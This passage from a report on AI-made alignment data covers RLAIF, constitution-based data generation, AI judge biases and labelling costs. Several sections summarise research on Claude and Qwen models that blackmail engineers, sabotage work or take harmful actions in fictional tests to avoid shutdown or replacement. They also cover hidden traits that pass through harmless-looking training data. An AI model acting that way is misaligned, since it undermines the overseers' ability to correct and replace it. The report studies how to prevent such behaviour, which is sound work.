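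After training on many such demonstrations, the model writes two replies to the same question. A judge model picks the reply that better follows a given principle, and these choices train a reward model in place of human comparisons. This second stage is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. In Anthropic's original version, AI judged only harmlessness, while people still compared replies for helpfulness. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), from Google, used AI comparisons to train a model to summarise text. Human raters liked the model's summaries about as much as those of a model trained on human comparisons.

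OpenAI's deliberative alignment, from 2024, is for models that reason in writing before they answer. The developer puts part of a written safety policy in the prompt, and the model works out how the policy applies before replying. For the question about the dog, it might reason that the user wants to harm an animal, find the relevant rule and refuse. Another model grades the reasoning and the reply against the policy, and the developer keeps only the best examples. The developer then removes the policy from the prompts and trains a new model on these examples, so the new model has to learn to recall the policy by itself. People write the policy, but not the reasoning or the replies.

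### What developers reported in 2025 and 2026

In 2024, people still did most of the judging. Interconnects' *Futures of the data foundry business model*, a newsletter article from the time of Llama 3.1, reported that models were replacing people in writing ordinary instructions but that developers still needed people for preference comparisons and evaluation.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) explains that Claude uses the company's written constitution to produce conversations, replies that fit the constitution's values, and rankings of possible replies, all of which can be used to train later models.

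Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) give the most detailed public account of such a pipeline in *Teaching Claude Why*. They wanted to stop Claude models from blackmailing engineers or sabotaging work in fictional scenarios, for example to avoid being shut down. One of their datasets, "difficult advice", puts the user, rather than the AI, in an ethical dilemma. In a published example, a power grid's cybersecurity architect asks how much network capacity automated defences should be able to affect without human approval. The current limit is 10%, and attackers are exploiting the wait for approval.

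Claude wrote every part of this exchange. Starting from a section of the constitution, it invented a scenario, wrote the architect's message and revised the message to sound more like a real person. It then drafted a reply under an added instruction to follow the constitution. A new instance of Claude read the exchange alongside the relevant section and rewrote the reply. In the published version, Claude declines to name a threshold, asks what caused an earlier outage, suggests automating only the most reversible actions, and says the decision should involve operations teams, executives and possibly regulators.

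The last rewrite was the most important step. Without it, the trained model misbehaved in 19% of test scenarios, compared with about 1% for the full pipeline. When the revision of the user's message was left out, the rate was 2%, which was within the margin of error of the full pipeline's rate.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on scenarios that closely resembled the tests. They generated about 10,000 transcripts (30 million tokens) and used an AI judge to keep only those in which the assistant behaved well. Training on these lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When they generated the replies with an instruction that encouraged ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and enlarging that dataset to 85 million tokens brought it to about 1%. Training on difficult advice achieved the same improvement with 3 million tokens and did better on a broader test of conduct.

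The 28-fold saving comes from one company's models and tests, so other developers may not get the same figure. But it shows that a count of alignment tokens can be misleading. The judge had approved the assistant's action in all the weaker transcripts, but those transcripts didn't explain well why the action was right.

OpenAI has reported similarly broad effects from a different method. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained models by reinforcement learning on realistic scenarios aimed at beneficial traits. They report improvements on dozens of benchmarks, including in domains outside the training data.

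Models have also begun to choose what data to make. In Chen, Wen and Kirchner's *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, AI systems proposed the training methods and the data for correcting ten kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. The strongest methods significantly reduced the failures and largely preserved general ability. This worked because people had already defined each failure in public benchmarks that measured it.

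### Documents about how an AI should act

Developers usually add documents about intended conduct, like the magazine article about the garden-centre assistant, during pretraining or midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training. They do this to change what the model expects an AI assistant to be like before they train it to be one.

Training on documents takes far more text than training on demonstrations, because the documents have to affect the model even though they are mixed with billions of tokens of ordinary writing. Repeating a few documents would mostly teach the model to recite them, so a generator has to express the same ideas in thousands of different forms.

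*Alignment Pretraining* used the most text. Its researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens. For each of 2,671 test questions, they generated an average of about 2,800 documents in which an AI faced a similar situation and chose the safe action. These documents added 5.5 billion tokens, or about 1%. Adding them cut the base model's share of harmful choices from 45% to 9%, and from 40% to 6% on 1,503 other questions with no generated documents. After identical post-training, and with an instruction to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained with the documents made harmful choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained without them.

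The tests were two-choice questions, which are much easier than real tasks. The documents also lowered average scores on seven ability benchmarks by two to four percentage points. Documents about AI systems behaving badly made the base model worse, but after post-training it made fewer harmful choices than the model with no added documents. Some of the benefit may therefore come from making the model familiar with the subject, regardless of how the AI systems in the documents behave.

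Anthropic's documents are about its constitution. To get variety, Kutasov and colleagues had Claude list about a hundred types of document, split them into several thousand subtypes, write several documents for each, and revise every one. Training on more than 300 million tokens of this material, including some fiction, reduced the rate of blackmail in tests from over 60% to 25%. A version with more emphasis on stories of admirable AIs reduced it from 65% to 19%. The rate was still falling at 350 million tokens. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness.

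Documents can also change what a model learns from later demonstrations. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents, then on the same preferences between cheeses, such as cream cheese over Brie. One model's documents explained these preferences by affordability, and the other's explained them by a liking for American things. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, and the second took more pro-American political positions.

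In a more serious test, Li and colleagues put models in the role of a company email agent that discovers it may be replaced. Training the models on 41 million tokens of documents and then on demonstrations reduced the rate of harmful actions from 68% to 5% in one Qwen model and from 54% to 7% in another. Demonstrations with reasoning, modelled on the supervised stage of deliberative alignment, reduced the rates to 48% and 14%. Models that had read the documents needed 10 to 60 times fewer demonstrations for a comparable result. But with up to 80,000 demonstrations with reasoning, one of the models did about as well without the documents.

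The table gives estimates of how long people would take to write each set, assuming that a writer finishes 2,000 words a day for 230 days a year and that a token is three quarters of a word. The constitution is over 35,000 tokens long, according to *Claude's new constitution* (Willison, 2026).

| Material | Tokens | Time for one writer |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's constitution | 35,000 | 13 days |
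| Difficult advice | 3 million | 5 years |
| Documents used by Li and colleagues | 41 million | 67 years |
| Anthropic's constitution documents and stories | 300 million | 490 years |
| Documents in *Alignment Pretraining* | 5.5 billion | 9,000 years |

A company could hire enough writers for the advice dataset, but could hardly hire enough for the last two rows. Larger models may need even more documents. If the documents have to make up 1% of the training text, a run of 17 trillion tokens would need 170 billion tokens of them. If a fixed amount is enough regardless of the length of the run, the demand is much smaller. *Alignment Pretraining* gives some support to the idea that a fixed amount is enough. A model given 500 million tokens of documents at the very end of base-model training made harmful choices 15% of the time after post-training, compared with 13% for a model given ten times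 as much throughout base-model training. But this comparison covered only one model size.

### How little it takes to override the documents

In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) tested how well such training holds up when later data contradicts it. They invented a world in which an AI assigns crews to trading runs, either by following a charter's rules or by choosing the cheapest crew. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, which has about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter. The model then learned the task from 8,192 examples in which both approaches gave the same answer. When the two later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time.

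Baines and colleagues then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured the cheapest crew. The model now followed the charter only 13% of the time. In conversation, it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before, so a developer who only asked the model about its principles would have missed the change.

The documents also helped less than one might hope with rules that the later examples left out. When the examples covered five of the charter's seven clauses, the documents raised compliance with the other two from 19% to 53% in GLM-4.5-Air, and from 26% to 37% in a smaller Gemma model. The gain shrank when Baines and colleagues replaced the documents' demonstrations of those two clauses with general descriptions. They also report that OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* found that the effects tended to disappear during reasoning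 training and brought no clear improvement on more realistic tests.

These results conflict with Anthropic's less than they seem to. Kutasov and colleagues followed their documents with training that was consistent with them, while Baines and colleagues deliberately introduced a conflict. The charter was also arbitrary. Ordinary human writing contains many objections to blackmail but nothing about which invented crew deserves a trading run, so the charter may have been easier to override. Most conditions in the stress test had only one training run, and its methods may be less effective than those of the large companies.

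A developer can't count on hundreds of millions of tokens of good documents to make up for a few hundred bad demonstrations. People can't read all the documents, but they can read a good sample of the demonstrations, which is probably a better use of their time.

### How good AI judgement is

The usual test of an AI judge is how often it agrees with people. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* that GPT-4 agreed with human judges in over 80% of comparisons, about as often as people agreed with each other.

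This is less reassuring than it sounds, because agreement is different from accuracy. If two judges each pick the better reply with probability p, and their mistakes are independent, they agree with probability

p² + (1 − p)².

If two judges comparing the same pair of replies are equally accurate and make mistakes independently, 80% agreement implies that each is right about 89% of the time. But two judges who always picked the longer reply would agree every time, and they would be right only half the time if length were unrelated to quality.

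AI judges can favour longer answers even when the extra text adds nothing. Zheng and colleagues took answers that contained lists and padded them with reworded copies of the same items. GPT-3.5 and an early Claude model preferred the padded answers in about 91% of cases, and GPT-4 in about 9%. GPT-4 and Claude also seemed to favour their own writing, while GPT-3.5 didn't, but the sample was too small to settle the matter. All of these judges are now obsolete, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. A developer can easily repeat the padding test on a new judge.

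A judge can introduce these preferences just by selecting examples, without training a reward model. In *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026) started with about 300,000 instructions and replies and chose subsets at random, by the model's loss, by a quality score or by variety. Models trained on the different subsets were about equally accurate but differed sharply in how often they refused requests, how long their answers were and how readily they agreed with the user. Each feature's enrichment, its share of the selected data divided by its share of the original pool, predicted the direction of the change. If 20% of the original replies are long and 60% of the selected ones are, the enrichment is 3, and the model will probably learn to write longer answers.

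Judges can also perform poorly in situations their training didn't cover. When Kutasov and colleagues selected transcripts with the preference model Anthropic used for RLHF, the results were even worse than with the prompted judge. They think the preference model was poor at judging how an AI should behave when acting on its own. The same Claude generation produced excellent data when it rewrote replies using the constitution, so a clear standard may matter more than whether the judge is a human or an AI.

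### Traits that pass through harmless-looking data

AI-made data can also pass on traits that nobody would notice by reading it. Cloud and colleagues called this subliminal learning in 2025. They told a teacher model to love a particular animal and had it continue sequences of random numbers. They removed everything except the numbers, then trained a student model on them. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often gave the teacher's.

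Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, argue that the effect is fragile. They trained a Qwen model on 10,000 sequences from a teacher model with a preference for wolves. The share of answers that mentioned wolves rose from 8.9% to as much as 50.4%, but only when the test used the same opening instructions as the training. Without those instructions, it was about 13%. The effect also depended on low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves compute by training a small add-on and leaving the original parameters unchanged. It was strongest for add-ons of intermediate size and disappeared when they trained all the parameters.

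Other studies have found the effect under a wider range of conditions. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found transfer between models with different starting parameters, training text, sizes and designs, although an early explanation was that the teacher and student had to start from the same parameters. Matching only how often the teacher used each number passed on a substantial part of the preference.

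Ordinary sentences can carry a preference too. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a teacher model with a preference for dolphins paraphrased sentences, and filters checked the meaning and removed signs of the preference. A student model trained on the paraphrases still developed a stronger preference for dolphins, even when the sentences were hostile to them. *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (2026) describes earlier work in which a dataset of concise answers transferred biases between model families, and none of the defences reliably detected them.

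The finding most directly relevant to RLAIF comes from *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a judge passed a trait to a student through its scores alone, but only with some pairs of models. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) argues that more data can make a hidden trait easier for the student to pick up, much as a larger sample makes a faint statistical pattern easier to detect.

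Most of these experiments planted a harmless preference on purpose, so they don't show that ordinary pipelines pass on serious faults. But they do show that developers can't rule this out just by reading the data. Developers often use one model to train the next in the same family, which is close to the setting where the effect first appeared. *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning* recommends testing a judge beforehand for a list of traits, but this only finds traits that someone thought to list, so developers still need to test the trained student.

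### Whether people are any better

A common and largely correct reply is that human raters are also noisy, inconsistent and easily flattered. Canale cites earlier work that linked AI assistants' habit of agreeing with users to the preference data used to train them. If raters reward replies that agree with them, a reward model will learn to do the same. Interconnects also warned in 2024 that buyers could no longer be sure a vendor's supposedly human data hadn't come from a model.

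But random mistakes are much easier to fix than shared ones. Suppose each person picks the better reply 70% of the time and their mistakes are independent. A majority of three people is right 78% of the time, a majority of five 84%, and a majority of nine 90%. An AI judge that is right 80% of the time may do better than any one person, but if its mistakes come from a consistent bias toward long answers, the majority of nine of its judgments will still be right only 80% of the time.

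Human raters' mistakes are only partly independent. If nearly all raters like flattery, a larger panel will only make the reward model favor flattery more consistently. An AI judge has an advantage in that case, because a developer can instruct it to ignore flattery and test the result the same day, which is faster than changing the habits of several hundred raters.

Some disagreement between raters reflects differences of opinion rather than mistakes. People may differ over how blunt a reply should be or how much risk an adult may choose to take. Collecting ratings from several people records these differences, which a single AI verdict hides. Jiang and colleagues also found that reward models match human ratings less well on replies that divide people, so AI labels are least reliable where asking more people would be most informative.

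### Sending the hard cases to people

A developer can combine the two sources by having a model label every comparison and sending only some to people. *Hybrid Preferences* (2024) trained a system to predict which comparisons would benefit from a human label. Reward models trained on the resulting mixture did better than those trained on human or AI labels alone. The comparisons that gained most from human labels were moderately complex or raised moderate safety concerns, possibly because models already label the easy ones well and people also struggle with the hardest.

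*RLTHF* (2025) used a reward model to find comparisons that an AI had probably mislabelled, and had people correct those. It reports matching the results of full human labelling with 6% to 7% of the human effort. Its tests used the human labels in two existing public datasets as the standard, so a developer with a new kind of task may save less.

Such a system can miss mistakes that the AI judge makes confidently. Suppose an AI judge labels 100,000 comparisons. It is confident about 90,000 of them and gets 95% right, and it is unsure about the other 10,000 and gets 60% right. That makes 4,500 confident mistakes and 4,000 unsure ones. If people label the unsure cases instead and get 85% right, the total falls from 8,500 mistakes to 6,000. Three quarters of the remaining mistakes are in the confident labels, which nobody checked.

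People therefore also need to check some of the confident labels. A random sample of 1,000 would contain about 50 mistakes, enough to show whether they share a pattern. If most of them involve long replies about mushrooms that sound expert but are wrong, the developer knows which comparisons to send to an expert next.

### Which tasks suit which source

Models are the better choice for large jobs with a clear written standard. They can produce varied prompts, rewrite replies to fit a principle, label pairs in which one reply is obviously better, and turn a constitution into millions of documents. They are also good at applying a rule consistently across a hundred thousand examples.

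People are more useful when the standard is missing, disputed or beyond an AI judge's knowledge. A fungus expert can spot a confident misidentification that an AI judge would reward, and a varied group of raters can show that a question has no agreed answer. People should also write or check the tests, because a model that makes the training data and then grades the result may share a blind spot with the model it trained.

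None of the methods removes people altogether. The table shows what they contribute to the basic version of each.

| Method | What people provide | What models provide |
|---|---|---|
| Self-Instruct | Seed tasks and rules for filtering | New tasks and replies |
| Constitutional AI | Principles, many of the starting prompts, and comparisons for helpfulness | Criticisms, rewrites and comparisons for harmlessness |
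| RLAIF | Instructions for the judge, and human ratings to check the results | Comparisons |
| Deliberative alignment | The written policy | Reasoning, replies and grades |
| Alignment documents | A constitution and instructions for the generator | The documents |

The judge in any of these methods may also have learned from earlier human comparisons, so a dataset with no new human labels can still depend on old ones.

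People also have to read enough of the output to notice what is wrong with it. The guidance that Kutasov and colleagues gave Claude for improving its prompts includes complaints that the invented users introduced themselves by name, explained too much and organised their messages too neatly. The instructions for the documents banned overused names, including Chen, Sarah and Emily.

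## Working out what alignment data costs

A preference comparison can cost a developer anywhere from less than a cent to several hundred dollars, depending on who makes it and how long it takes. Multiplying the number of comparisons by the price of each underestimates the total, because developers also pay for instructions, checks and work they throw away. With AI labels, those extras can cost far more than the labels.

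### A formula for the budget

Suppose a developer wants M usable comparisons from human labellers. The cost is roughly

human cost = F + (M / k) × (n × p + q).

F is the fixed cost of writing instructions, recruiting and training labellers, and connecting their work to the training software. Only a share k of the comparisons passes quality control, so the developer must buy M/k comparisons to get M usable ones. Each comparison goes to n people at a price of p per label, and checking it costs q on average.

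For AI labels, the formula becomes

AI cost = F + (M / k) × (g + j) + A × h.

Here g is the cost of generating the two replies and j is the cost of the judge's label. The last term pays people to audit A of the labels at a price of h each. (Human labellers also need replies to compare, but g is too small beside their pay to matter.)

*VickreyFeedback* (2024), which treats building a preference dataset as a procurement problem, notes that the cost of a reply grows with the combined length of the prompt and the reply. To estimate the cost in dollars, Denain and Wu divide the number of operations by the speed the chip actually achieves, then multiply by the rental price. If a model with 70 billion parameters writes two replies of 500 tokens each, it uses about 1.4 × 10^14 operations. A chip running at 10% of its peak speed of 10^15 operations a second takes 1.4 seconds to do this, which costs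 about a tenth of a cent at $2.25 an hour. If the model writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning for each reply, the pair costs about 3.5 cents.

The human overheads are much larger. *WebGPT* (2021) describes how OpenAI collected data for a model that answered questions by searching the web. OpenAI used 56 contractors, most with a degree, and gave them a video and detailed written instructions. Candidates first did a paid trial of a few hours, which the researchers checked by hand. The researchers also did about 100 comparison tasks themselves and gave the same tasks to all the labellers, to measure how often everyone agreed. If all 56 contractors took part, OpenAI paid for about 5,600 labels on 100 comparisons.

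Discarded work is harder to predict. Lambert says that a typical contract for preference data delivers weekly batches over six weeks, and that a smaller contract costs about $500,000. The developer will probably discard more of the early batches, while it and the vendor are still agreeing on what a good comparison looks like. At $5 each, $500,000 buys 100,000 comparisons. If the developer discards half of the first two weeks' work, about 83,000 are left, and each usable comparison costs $6.

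Comparisons also go out of date. Lambert says they work best when the replies come from the model being trained or a closely related one, so a developer can't stockpile them for future models. In his newsletter, Interconnects, he describes a first attempt at Hugging Face, where the data did little to improve the model. The team had to keep collecting comparisons until the contract ended, using replies from models it had little confidence in. Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data they never used to train a final model.

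### What a label costs

The best-documented price comparison is now mostly of historical interest. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated the cost of choosing between two summaries of a Reddit post. GPT-4 then charged $0.03 per 1,000 tokens read and $0.06 per 1,000 written. The judge read 830 tokens and wrote 61, and it did this twice with the summaries in opposite orders, because judges tend to favour one position:

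2 × (830 × $0.03 + 61 × $0.06) / 1,000 ≈ $0.06.

For human labels, the researchers used Google Cloud's price of about $0.11 per 50 words. Each post and its summaries together averaged 304 words, so a label cost $0.67, about 11 times the AI price. They note that these estimates leave out the cost of training people, hiring experts and setting up the AI judge.

A human preference costs at least a hundred times as much as an AI one, by Lambert's figures for 2026. He puts the human preference at $1 or more, sometimes above $10 per prompt, and the AI one at under $0.01. He also says that human labour costs have stayed roughly constant while models have become better and cheaper. His example of an AI judge is GPT-4o, a 2024 model, and a newer judge that reasons at length could cost several times as much.

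People will do very simple comparisons for less than Lambert's lower figure. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk $1.45 to answer 20 two-choice questions about bargaining, or roughly 7 cents per question. The questions needed no expert knowledge, and the researchers included some with obvious answers to catch inattentive workers. A developer couldn't expect a careful judgement about legal advice at that price.

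Having several people label each example multiplies the cost. In *HRLAIF* (2024), three people labelled each pair for a total of ¥6.3. Ranking nine replies to a single prompt cost about ¥150 with human labels and ¥0.32 with AI labels. A more careful AI procedure, which handled maths and multiple-choice questions in stages, cost ¥0.35 and improved overall accuracy by 9.75%. It is therefore cheap to try improving an AI labeller before replacing it with people.

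But paying for more AI answers doesn't always help. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, averaging 16 answers from the judge lowered its agreement with people from 78% to between 73% and 76%. At the GPT-4 prices above, those 16 answers would have cost about $0.91, more than a human label. Improving the prompt was a better use of money. A more detailed prompt that also asked for reasoning raised agreement only from 76% to 78%, but people preferred the resulting model's summaries 59% of the time.

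### What experts are paid

Most expert labels cost more than Lambert's range. In October 2026, recruiters advertised $400 an hour for attorneys, $170 for condensed matter physicists and up to $120 for software engineers, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Poets could earn up to $150 and dermatologists up to $250 through Mercor, which supplies experts to AI developers, according to Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*.

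Average rates are lower. Dagens PS's *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI*, a Swedish article on the same market, gives an average of $111 an hour at Mercor and $31 for AI trainers in general, with simple tasks paying $12 to $25. Rates for similar work vary widely between companies. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job adverts, lists pay for work in law, medicine and finance on 4 December 2026 as $300 an hour at Surge AI and $24 at Volga Partners. Workers may also receive less than the advertised pay. Dagens PS cites a Finnish report on a company that offered data labellers €26 an hour or more, while workers described earning as little as €3.

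The developer pays more than the worker earns, because the supplier takes a share. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue to contractors, according to *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese summary of leaked financial documents. If other suppliers do the same, a label costs the developer about one and a half times what the worker earns for making it. The times in this table are assumptions.

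| Labeller | Hourly pay | Minutes per comparison | Price to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person doing simple tasks | $20 | 3 | $1.50 |
| Average AI trainer | $31 | 5 | $3.90 |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | 15 | $42 |
| Attorney at the top advertised rate | $400 | 30 | $300 |

The attorney earns 20 times as much per hour as the person doing simple tasks and takes ten times as long per label, so each label costs 200 times as much. Task difficulty therefore affects the budget about as much as the hourly rate does.

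### Budgets for three dataset sizes

To put prices into the formulas, we assume that fixed costs are $50,000 for either kind of label and that 80% of comparisons are usable. A human label costs $5, and checking adds $0.50 per comparison. An AI label costs $0.01, generating the replies costs $0.001, and people audit 2,000 AI labels at $10 each. We use the √log M law to predict the relative gains.

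| Usable comparisons | Relative gain | Human labels alone | Full human cost | AI labels alone | Full AI cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1.00 | $50,000 | $119,000 | $100 | $70,000 |
| 100,000 | 1.12 | $500,000 | $738,000 | $1,000 | $71,000 |
| 1 million | 1.22 | $5 million | $6.9 million | $10,000 | $84,000 |

Human labels cost 500 times as much as AI labels, but for 10,000 comparisons the full human budget is only 1.7 times the AI one. Nearly all of the AI budget goes on instructions and audits, which still require people. A developer who skipped those could get the labels for $100, but wouldn't know whether they were any good. The cost advantage of AI labels grows with dataset size, and at a million comparisons the human budget is over 80 times as large.

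With human labels, improvement also gets expensive quickly. Each percentage point of gain costs roughly $50,000 between 10,000 and 100,000 comparisons, and roughly $600,000 between 100,000 and a million. With AI labels, going from 10,000 comparisons to a million adds less than $14,000 in total. The developer then has little reason to economise on labels, and worries mainly about whether the judge's mistakes follow a pattern.

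The table assumes the same gain from human and AI labels, which overstates the gain from AI labels if the judge is biased. The gains are also theoretical and apply to ordinary prompts, not to rare and dangerous ones. Adding AI labels to a dataset that already has human ones may not improve the model further. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, people preferred the model trained on human labels to the starting model 74% of the time. They preferred the model trained on both human and AI labels to the starting model 71% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

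### If selection works, or experts are needed

Active selection could reduce these budgets. The Google DeepMind team used it to match the results of 200,000 ordinary comparisons with fewer than 20,000 chosen ones. At the prices above for human comparisons, that would cut the cost from $1.4 million to under $190,000.

With AI labels, the same method would save only about $2,500, which is unlikely to cover the engineering work. With human labels, organising several hundred labellers around the method's frequent model updates would use up some of the saving. The DeepMind team avoided this problem by using a simulated judge.

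Needing experts has the opposite effect. The next table shows how the cost of a dataset of 100,000 comparisons changes, using the $42 price for an average Mercor expert and assuming that checks cost 10% of the label price. The estimate for active selection also assumes that 10,000 chosen comparisons are as useful as 100,000 unselected ones.

| How the developer gets the comparisons | Cost |
|---|---|
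| AI labels with human audits | $71,000 |
| General labellers, with active selection | $119,000 |
| AI labels, plus 1,000 expert comparisons on a dangerous subject | $129,000 |
| Experts, with active selection | $628,000 |
| General labellers | $738,000 |
| Experts | $5.8 million |

Using experts for everything costs about eight times as much as using general labellers, and most of that money would go on pairs that anyone could judge. Buying expert labels only for the cases that need them makes more sense. Even at the attorney's price of $300, a thousand usable comparisons would cost about $410,000, including checks and discarded work, whereas 100,000 would cost about $41 million.

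Other kinds of alignment data also combine cheap and expensive work. Anthropic's dataset of difficult advice contains 3 million tokens, which would take one person about five years to write. At the average AI trainer's pay plus the usual mark-up, that would cost about $420,000. A 70-billion-parameter model could write the same amount in under three hours of processor time, for less than $10, if it worked at the speed of the large rewriting project described earlier. Anthropic's pipeline also wrote drafts and revisions, probably with a larger model, but even a hundred times the cost would be under $1,000. The human work went into writing the constitution and designing the prompts, and nobody has published what that cost.

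### What the suppliers' revenue shows

Actual spending is much harder to find than prices. The usual substitute is the revenue of the companies that supply the data.

Scale AI had revenue of about $870 million in 2024 and expected $2 billion in 2025, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Zhu and Kang's *Human Data is (Probably) More Expensive Than Compute for Training Frontier LLMs*. Surge AI took in about $1.2 billion in 2024, according to 硅星人Pro's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), a Chinese report on data suppliers that cites Forbes. The Information reported in *Mercor’s Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show* that Mercor's gross revenue was $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70% more than in all of 2025.

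Headlines often use annualised revenue instead, which multiplies a recent month's revenue by twelve. The research firm Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue reached $760 million at the end of 2025 and $3 billion by the end of October 2026. The 2025 figure is about twice what Mercor earned that year, so annualised revenue doesn't show how much developers have already spent.

Zhu and Kang compared spending on data with spending on compute. They divided the total estimated 2024 revenue of suppliers including Scale, Surge, Mercor and Labelbox by the compute cost of the final training runs of leading models released that year. The models included GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3. By this measure, data labelling cost about 3.1 times as much as compute, and they concluded that high-quality human data was likely to become the bottleneck for AI progress.

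The ratio compares two different kinds of total. A supplier's revenue includes payments for data used in experiments and failed projects, and for batches that the customer threw away, while the compute figure covers only the final run of each released model. Zhu and Kang acknowledge that they exclude earlier research and the cost of building data centres. Developers pay for that research too, and Denain and Wu found that final runs accounted for only 10% to 23% of research compute spending at the three companies they studied. If those shares held for the developers in Zhu and Kang's sample, labelling would have cost 30% to 70% as much as research compute, rather than 310%.

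The comparison also sets revenue from all of these suppliers' customers against compute for only a handful of models. Denain and Wu put OpenAI's spending on research compute in 2024 at about $5 billion, more than twice the combined revenue of Scale and Surge. Interconnects wrote that year that human data could still look cheap beside the cost of chips, which fits these totals better than Zhu and Kang's headline does.

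Zhu and Kang also report that labelling costs grew 88-fold from 2023 to 2024, compared with 1.3-fold for compute. They say that Mercor largely drives this figure and that they don't expect such growth to continue. But the figure can't describe total spending. Sacra estimates that Mercor's annualised revenue rose from $1 million to $34.6 million during 2024. Even $34.6 million is less than 2% of what Scale and Surge took in that year, so Mercor could hardly have moved the total. It could dominate the result only if the 88 is some kind of average of the companies' separate growth rates that gives tiny and large companies equal weight.

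### The assumed price of $100

Zhu and Kang support their argument with two smaller models whose developers published more detail. MiniMax trained its M1 model by reinforcement learning on about 140,000 examples, using about $500,000 of compute. At an assumed $100 per example, the data would have cost $14 million, or 28 times as much as the compute. SkyRL-SQL, a model that writes database queries, used 600 examples and $360 of compute. At the same assumed price, its data would have cost $60,000, or 167 times as much as the compute.

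Zhu and Kang add that the data would still cost more than the compute if their prices were ten times too high. That is correct, but for MiniMax the result reverses soon afterwards:

| Price per sample | Cost of MiniMax's 140,000 samples | Multiple of the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $14 million | 28 |
| $10 | $1.4 million | 2.8 |
| $3.57 | $500,000 | 1 |
| $1 | $140,000 | 0.28 |
| $0.01 | $1,400 | 0.003 |

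A price of $100 is plausible for a difficult problem that an expert writes and solves, but not for an ordinary preference comparison. MiniMax didn't report what it paid, and Zhu and Kang's price applies only if the data was made by people rather than by another model. Even if the $14 million is right, it is about a tenth of the $141 million that MiniMax spent on research compute in the year to September 2025, according to Denain and Wu.

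The examples are also weak evidence about alignment. Training a model to write correct database queries teaches it a skill, and a program can check the result. Such skills may well need expensive data, as the argument claims, but that isn't a reason to think that the data for teaching a model to be honest costs 167 times as much as the compute.

### What no public figure isolates

Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the suppliers' revenue comes from alignment data. In *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, Mercor's chief executive, Foody (2026), describes its business as evaluation, post-training and simulated workplaces for AI agents, sold to ordinary companies as well as AI developers. About 91% of Mercor's revenue in early 2026 came from makers of foundation models, but that figure doesn't show what the purchases were for. Scale has a subsidiary for image work,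 so its total revenue includes data that has nothing to do with language models.

Even a complete set of invoices might not show what alignment data costs, because one hour of work, billed at a single rate, can include both alignment and other training. Suppose a lawyer spends an hour grading a model's draft contracts. She may mark down a missing clause, which mostly teaches the model law, and also a reply that hid the model's uncertainty from the client, which teaches it honesty.

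Other costs never appear in supplier revenue. Interconnects noted in 2024 that Google was already bringing labellers in-house, which moves their pay into the company's wage bill. When a developer replaces human labels with AI ones, the cost moves into the compute budget, and Denain and Wu have no separate figure for generated data. A developer could therefore double its use of alignment data while spending less on suppliers.

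Any comparison with compute depends heavily on the missing figure. If a fifth of supplier revenue went on alignment, the corrected range of 30% to 70% of research compute would become 6% to 14%. If a twentieth did, it would be under 4%. Both shares are guesses, and the public evidence doesn't show which is closer to the truth.

### Whether the hunger for text raises the bill

The cost formulas don't include the amount of pretraining text, so a developer who trains the next model on ten times as many tokens doesn't automatically need more comparisons. The limited evidence on larger models suggests that they often need no more corrective examples than smaller ones. The cost of generating replies rises with model size, but it starts at a tenth of a cent.

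Documents about how an AI should behave are the main exception, because a training run of 17 trillion tokens might need 170 billion tokens of them. A 70-billion-parameter model could generate them for roughly $220,000 to $450,000, assuming the speeds reported for earlier rewriting projects and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per processor-hour. Careful revision could multiply that cost several times, but it would still be small compared with the cost of training a frontier model.

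A shortage of text could indirectly raise the cost of alignment data. If developers respond by spending more on experts to write new material, they could drive up the pay of people who might otherwise have worked on alignment data. According to Dagens PS, Foody has said that demand is three to four times what his company, Mercor, can supply, though he has an interest in describing its product as scarce. There is no direct evidence that the shortage of web text has caused this demand.

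Harder tasks are a better explanation. As models improve, they no longer learn much from easy examples, so developers need more experts and more of each expert's time. Dagens PS describes a mathematician who writes problems for Surge. He was convinced that no model would solve them within two years, but then saw ChatGPT solve one in half an hour. If an expert has to write five problems to find one the model can't solve, k falls to a fifth of its previous value and each usable problem costs five times as much at the same hourly rate.

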